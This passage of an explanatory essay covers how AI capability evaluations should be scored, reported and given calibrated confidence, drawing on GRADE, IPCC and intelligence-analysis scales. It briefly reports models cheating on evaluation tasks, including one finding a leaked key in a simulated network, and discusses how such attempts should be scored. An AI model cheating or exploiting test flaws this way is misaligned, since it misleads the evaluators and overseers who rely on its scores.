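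The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's results. If a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, succeeding honestly on 40, failing on 30 and cheating on 30, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the choice of rule had a similar effect at every length, and success fell with task length as gradually as METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, counting cheating as success instead of failure would make the time horizon about nine times as long.

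None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the task as intended, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out those attempts assumes they would otherwise have gone like the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass the test by any means, including exploiting its flaws. METR didn't consider its June figures robust, and the two higher ones are far beyond the 16 hours it had said its tasks could measure reliably. A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again, as OpenAI did after GPT-5.3-Codex found a leaked key in a simulated network.

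Picking the best of several runs also inflates a score. The model that always gets 100 of the science questions right, and has an even chance on each of the others, would score 75% on average, and its score would typically vary by about 2.5 points from run to run. If its developer ran the exam ten times and published the highest score, that score would average about 79%. Counting a question as solved if any of the ten attempts gets it right measures something different, and would give almost 100%.

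*The Capability Frontier* tries to correct for errors in both directions. It covers 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and estimates the best result they could achieve together at each cost. Compared with each benchmark's best model at the same cost, using several models cut errors by 54% on average, and allowing repeated runs as well cut them by 82%. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is easy to misread because the 82% is this reduction in errors. If the best single model scored 80%, cutting its errors by 82% would raise the score to 96.4%. The higher score would come from a group of models, so it doesn't show that any one of them is better than its own score suggests.

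### What a report needs to specify

Verma writes that a result "is best read as a sentence, not a scalar", meaning that a number needs its conditions attached. Before anyone can read a score as a capability, the evaluator has to specify at least the following:

1. What was under test. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box. In the same way, a filter that blocks dangerous answers changes what the whole product does but leaves the model's own capability intact.
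2. The range of tasks that the claim covers.
3. The conditions, including the exact version of the model, the prompts, tools, token limits and software, and how hard the evaluator tried to improve performance.
4. The standard of success. The evaluator should say whether the score is an average, the share of tasks solved at least once or the share solved every time, and how many attempts the model had.
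5. The marking rules, including how the evaluator extracted answers and treated refusals, unfinished answers and cheating.

For the science model, an evaluator might write that this version, without tools, averaged 75% over ten attempts at each of 200 four-option questions, and got 130 of the questions right in at least nine of the ten. Almost no answers were cut off, refusals counted as wrong, and there was no sign of cheating. A laboratory could infer that the model dependably answers about 65% of such questions correctly under those conditions. The model might still be able to answer the other 70 questions, because nobody has tried them with better prompts or a tool for calculations.

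## How to attach confidence to a capability claim

A laboratory that knows exactly how an evaluator obtained the score of 75% still has to decide how confident to be that the model can help with the laboratory's own protocols. The usual 95% interval, from 69% to 81%, reflects only random variation in the evaluator's sample of questions and attempts. Some people would express all the remaining uncertainty as a probability. Others would give numbers only for the tested tasks and use graded terms, such as "low confidence", for anything beyond them.

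Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed a method for arguing that engineered systems are safe, favour expressing confidence as a probability, at least in principle. They define confidence as the degree of belief in a claim and consider a probability the most natural way to quantify it, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains. But *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells climate scientists that nobody should interpret a level of confidence as a probability.

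Stating confidence as a number helps people who have to act on the claim. An evaluator who should restrict a model whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5% can't tell from "low confidence" whether to restrict it. The argument for using words instead is that a number needs a basis, such as repeated draws from a pool of exam questions. Most laboratory work has nothing comparable, and a reader can't distinguish a guess of 60% from a measurement of 60%.

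### Adding up the errors

Suppose other experts write a new four-option exam in graduate science, and the evaluator wants to predict the model's accuracy on questions of that kind. Her prediction could be wrong because of the 200 questions in the original exam (a standard deviation of 3.1 points) or the wording of the prompts (2 points). It could also be wrong because the two exams differ in ways she can't foresee. To estimate this transfer error, she looks up how far earlier models' scores on one science exam missed their scores on later ones, and gets 8 points. If the three errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

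√(3.1² + 2² + 8²) ≈ 8.8

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this distance on either side of 75%, from about 58% to 92%. Asking the model an unlimited number of the original questions would only narrow the interval to 59% to 91%. If she could halve the transfer error, perhaps by using past exams more like the new one, the interval would run from 64% to 86%.

If she treats the combined error as normal and has no other information, she can use the same calculation to work out how confident to be. If sampling error were the only error, she would be 95% sure that the model's accuracy is at least 70%. With all three errors, she should be only 71% sure. She could still be 96% sure that it is at least 60%, so weakening the claim can restore much of the lost confidence.

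All of this depends on the 8-point estimate. Scores on two 200-question exams would differ by chance alone, so the raw misses would have had a standard deviation of about 9.1 points, and she has to subtract the sampling error of both exams to avoid counting it twice. If she had only ten past misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 14.6 points. The interval for the new exam would run from 62% to 88% using the lower figure, and from about 45% upwards using the higher one. If earlier models had scored four points lower on the later exams on average, she should also move the whole interval down by four points.

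Eight points is at least a realistic size. Krumdick and colleagues predicted models' scores on unfamiliar tasks with an average error of just under 7 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 9 if the errors were roughly normal. But their method used other models' results on those tasks. An evaluator predicting a completely new kind of work would have no such results and no record of past errors.

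The choice of analysis adds uncertainty too. Zhu's estimates of how fast AI prices fell ranged from 29% to 59% a year across six combinations of statistical method and linking benchmarks. Reporting all six, as Zhu did, shows readers how much the estimate depends on these choices without requiring anyone to judge how likely each choice is to be right.

### Multiplying credences along a chain

Many claims depend on several steps. Suppose the laboratory argues that the model would do well without answer options, that its knowledge extends to the methods in the laboratory's protocols, and that it can find errors in a protocol, not just answer questions about one. The staff give these steps credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

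If the staff judged each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, they can multiply their credences, and the probability that all three links hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If they judged each link without assuming the others, they can multiply only if the links are independent. When nobody knows how the links are related, the probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. The links' probabilities of failing are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If no two links ever fail together, the probability that one of them fails is 0.6, which leaves 0.40. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the argument fails only when its weakest link does, which leaves 0.70.

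The three links probably overlap somewhat, since a model that had memorised the exam might fail at all of them for the same reason. The answer is therefore probably between 0.50 and 0.70. The staff could avoid the problem by asking, "If the model does well without options, how likely is it to know our methods?"

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The claim was that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They used invented credences, such as 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three main sub-claims. Multiplying the credences gave about 0.2, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound below zero, which they rounded up to 0. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would have needed a credence of about 99.3%, and this was only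 a fragment of a much larger argument. The lower bound holds however the doubts are related, although they list independence among its assumptions.

Many safety engineers distrust the arithmetic because it produces these low figures. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think it may often be impossible to get reliable absolute probabilities. The calculation treats every link as necessary, but a claim can often survive when one fails. In Zhu's audit of a capability scale, for instance, the ranking of models barely changed even though the first of four linked inferences failed.

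The model might be good at checking protocols even if it does badly on exam questions without answer options. If the staff would still give the claim a credence of 0.2 after learning that some link had failed, their total credence should be 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.2, or about 0.60. A second argument with unrelated weaknesses would help more. If each of two such arguments had a 50% chance of establishing the claim, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 75%.

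Someone still has to supply the credences. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as the experts in a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Outsiders could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which they can't easily do with a developer's private judgement. But a panel of similar models could make the same mistake every time. When the experts are human, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that each write down an assessment before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

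### Grades for evidence

Climate scientists combine both approaches. Under the rules that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, researchers first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these they can derive a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". How far they may go depends on what they know:

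| What researchers know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction or order of magnitude | A level of confidence, where possible |
| A range | A probability for the range, where possible |
| The probability of an outcome, or of every value | Those probabilities |

By these rules, an evaluator could give a probability for the new exam score but not for expert-level reasoning, which people define in different ways. Researchers also must not use "about as likely as not", the term for a probability of 33% to 66%, to mean that they don't know. An evaluator who reported a 50% credence that the model can check protocols, just because they didn't know whether it could, would break this rule.

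American intelligence analysts keep likelihood and confidence apart more strictly. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for all US intelligence agencies, defines likelihood as the chance of an event and confidence as the strength of the basis for a judgement. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University found that policymakers had struggled with sentences that contained both.

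Two evaluators can have the same credence in a claim when only one of them has reason for high confidence in it, and the difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose one evaluator is 70% sure that the model can answer questions without being given answer options, because 7 of 10 similar models could. Another is 70% sure because 700 of 1,000 could. If both then see five more similar models fail, the success rate falls to 47% for the first evaluator and stays just under 70% for the second.

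Words for likelihood mean different things to different people. "Likely" means 55% to 80% to an American intelligence analyst and 66% to 100% to a climate scientist, so a 60% chance is "likely" in one system and "about as likely as not" in the other. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that readers who don't see the numbers translate such words into a wide range of percentages. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages beside its judgements as early as January 1976, according to the CIA.

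Medicine has a more explicit way to grade evidence, called GRADE. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, uses it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers can lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons. AI evaluators could adapt the reasons as follows:

| Reason for a lower rating | Possible equivalent for the science exam |
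|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The model had seen some questions, or the answer key is wrong |
| Inconsistency | Other harnesses or exams give very different scores |
| Indirectness | The claim is about protocols, but the test used exam questions |
| Imprecision | There were too few questions |
| Publication bias | The developer published only its best results |

GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* also lists reasons to raise a rating, including a very large effect and a response that grows with the dose. An evaluator might similarly trust a result more if the model's success rate fell steadily as the questions became harder, because memorised answers wouldn't normally follow that pattern.

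All of these scales still depend on judgement. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently, but defends the system because it makes their reasons visible. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* criticises the climate scale more harshly, saying that researchers often state an expert opinion that nobody else could reproduce. It recommends basing the grades on systematic reviews of the evidence.

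### Where AI assessors use grades

AI has no equivalent of these shared scales. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for how developers should assess confidence, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to use test results to judge risk. One exception made by researchers is Salaudeen and colleagues' set of three grades for claims from GPQA. Developers use phrases such as "cannot rule out", but these have no agreed meaning.

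*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype rating scale for outside audits, which scores each stage of a system's development from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the assessors didn't get enough access to judge, a 2 means that they had access and found the work below basic industry expectations, and a 4 means that the work met the best current practice. The separate grade for poor access is a good idea because it keeps readers from mistaking a lack of information for a bad result. But the ratings measure how well people built and managed the system, not how likely any capability claim is to be true.

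The overall rating is that of the worst stage. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on the method that Barrett and colleagues used, likewise calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. For the laboratory's three links, a weakest-link rule would give 0.70, the highest overall confidence the credences allow. The rule helps show where to do more work, but it ignores how small doubts accumulate. If ten independent links each had a credence of 0.9, the rule would give 0.9, but the chance of all ten holding would be only about 35%.

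Another approach is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", such as "seven out of ten doubts resolved". These show progress without requiring anyone to invent a probability, but they leave out how serious the remaining doubts are, and an assessor could improve the ratio by listing and resolving trivial ones.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state their conclusions about a model's capability and risk. To get full credit, they must also explain, in words or numbers, how much particular tests contributed to those conclusions. A reader could then see, for example, that a firm conclusion rested almost entirely on one automated exam.

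### Checking whether stated confidence was right

Probabilities have the advantage that people can check them against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score. To calculate it, the checker subtracts each claim's outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) from its stated probability, squares the differences, and averages the squares. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who gives ten claims a probability of 80% each scores 0.16 if eight are true and 0.34 if only five are.

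The score rewards two skills. One is calibration, which means that claims given a probability of 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time. The other is telling true claims from false ones. A forecaster who knows that half of the claims are true and gives each one a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe.

Checking intervals means measuring their coverage, which is how often they contain the value they were meant to contain. Good 95% intervals should do so about 19 times out of 20. Twenty intervals are too few for a firm verdict, because with a method that has only 80% coverage, at least 18 intervals would still contain the value in about one in five sets of 20. The checker also has to look at width, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the value.

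An evaluator can test her judgement by predicting a benchmark score before anyone runs the benchmark. For a single score on a new 200-question exam, she should widen her interval slightly, to between 57% and 93%, because that exam will have sampling error too. She records the prediction with the date, the harness and her reasons, then runs the test. After doing this for many models and exams, she will know how often her intervals contain the actual score and have a better estimate of the transfer error. Predictions based on Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what questions demand did well in a check of this kind.

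Grades such as "moderate" are harder to check. A reviewer could count how often later studies overturn findings with each grade, and findings with high grades should be overturned less often than those with low grades. But there is no correct rate for "moderate", so a reviewer can never show that an assessor used the word too freely.

### How well models predict their own success

A model's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed can be too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, before letting them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better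 at distinguishing between these tasks, although Anthropic's Claude models showed some improvement.

In another experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. It could decline an offer, or accept it and gain a dollar if it succeeded or lose a dollar if it failed. By design, each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. After seeing their own failures, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned considerably more. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates of success, so the poor results came mainly from errors in those estimates.

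On SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues asked models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve partway through a task. Reasoning models did no better than others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may differ.

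More recent results from Suvarna and colleagues show the same tendency. On the 100 terminal tasks of TBLite, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task in the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

On TBLite, the models' estimates of their own success had Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Using each model's average success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. The models didn't have those averages, but evaluators usually do, so evaluators would have gained nothing by using the models' estimates instead.

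In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence contains any information specific to that model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no. After adjusting for overall differences in ability, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

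Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, worked out the answer. On factual questions, models largely agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said they could answer them. This could explain why the models in Barkan and colleagues' study did better than chance, since a model can recognise a hard task without any information about its own abilities.

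A model's confidence in an answer it has already given isn't safe to rely on either. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting images in the life sciences, had models rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. No model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right. A laboratory shouldn't treat a model's stated confidence that it can check protocols as evidence of that ability.

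### Grading the five claims

An evaluator might grade the claims people draw from a model's 150 right answers out of 200 as follows. She has the marked answers but hasn't checked whether the model saw the questions during training. She starts by rating the evidence for each claim "high" and lowers the rating for the reasons in GRADE. She then restates the claim so that someone could check it, and gives it a separate credence. The grades and credences are illustrative, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

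| Claim | Version to check | Evidence | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored 75% on this set | Rechecking every mark and answer key leaves the score between 73% and 77% | High | 90% |
| It would score about 75% on new questions written in the same way | Its accuracy on them is between 65% and 85% | Moderate | 85% |
| It knows graduate science | Without options, it answers at least half of such questions in each of physics, chemistry and biology | Low | 50% to 75% |
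| It can help with research tasks | It catches at least 70% of the faults in the laboratory's protocols | Very low | 20% to 60% |
| It reasons scientifically at expert level | None that experts agree on | Very low | None |

A new result can strengthen the evidence about a claim while lowering the credence in it. If the model scored 55% on 200 questions written after its training ended, the evaluator would have strong evidence about its performance on new questions and should conclude that the claim is almost certainly false.

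She has a direct record of the score on this set, and her remaining doubt is mostly about the answer key. Having other experts check the key would settle that doubt. If they disputed many of the answers, she would lower her rating of the evidence to moderate until they resolved the disagreements.

Possible contamination lowers the grade of the evidence about new questions by one level. If sampling and prompt wording were the only sources of uncertainty, she would be about 99% sure of a range as wide as 65% to 85%, so most of her doubt is about leaked questions. A score near 75% on fresh questions would restore the grade to high and raise her credence, while proof of a leak would lower both.

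The evidence for the claim that the model knows graduate science drops another level because the model could choose from four options. Removing the options and reporting each subject separately would raise that level again. If the model then answered only 30% of the chemistry questions correctly, the claim would fail, however well the model did in physics.

The claim that the model can help with research loses one level for possible contamination and two because answering exam questions is so unlike checking protocols, which is why her range of credences is wide. If the laboratory tested the model on 50 of its own faulty protocols and the model caught 40, she could disregard the exam and rate the new evidence as moderate, taking off one level for the small number of protocols. Starting with no view about the success rate, she would then be about 93% sure that the model catches at least 70%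 of such faults. The laboratory should also test it on sound protocols, because a model that calls nearly everything faulty would catch most faults but be useless.

The evaluator doesn't assign a credence to the claim that the model reasons at an expert level, because there is no agreed way to check it. She could replace it with a narrower claim, such as that experts would rate the model's experimental designs as highly as those of working scientists, without knowing which were which. The exam is very weak evidence for this claim too, but a blind comparison could raise the grade to high. She could also state a probability before the comparison and check it against the result.
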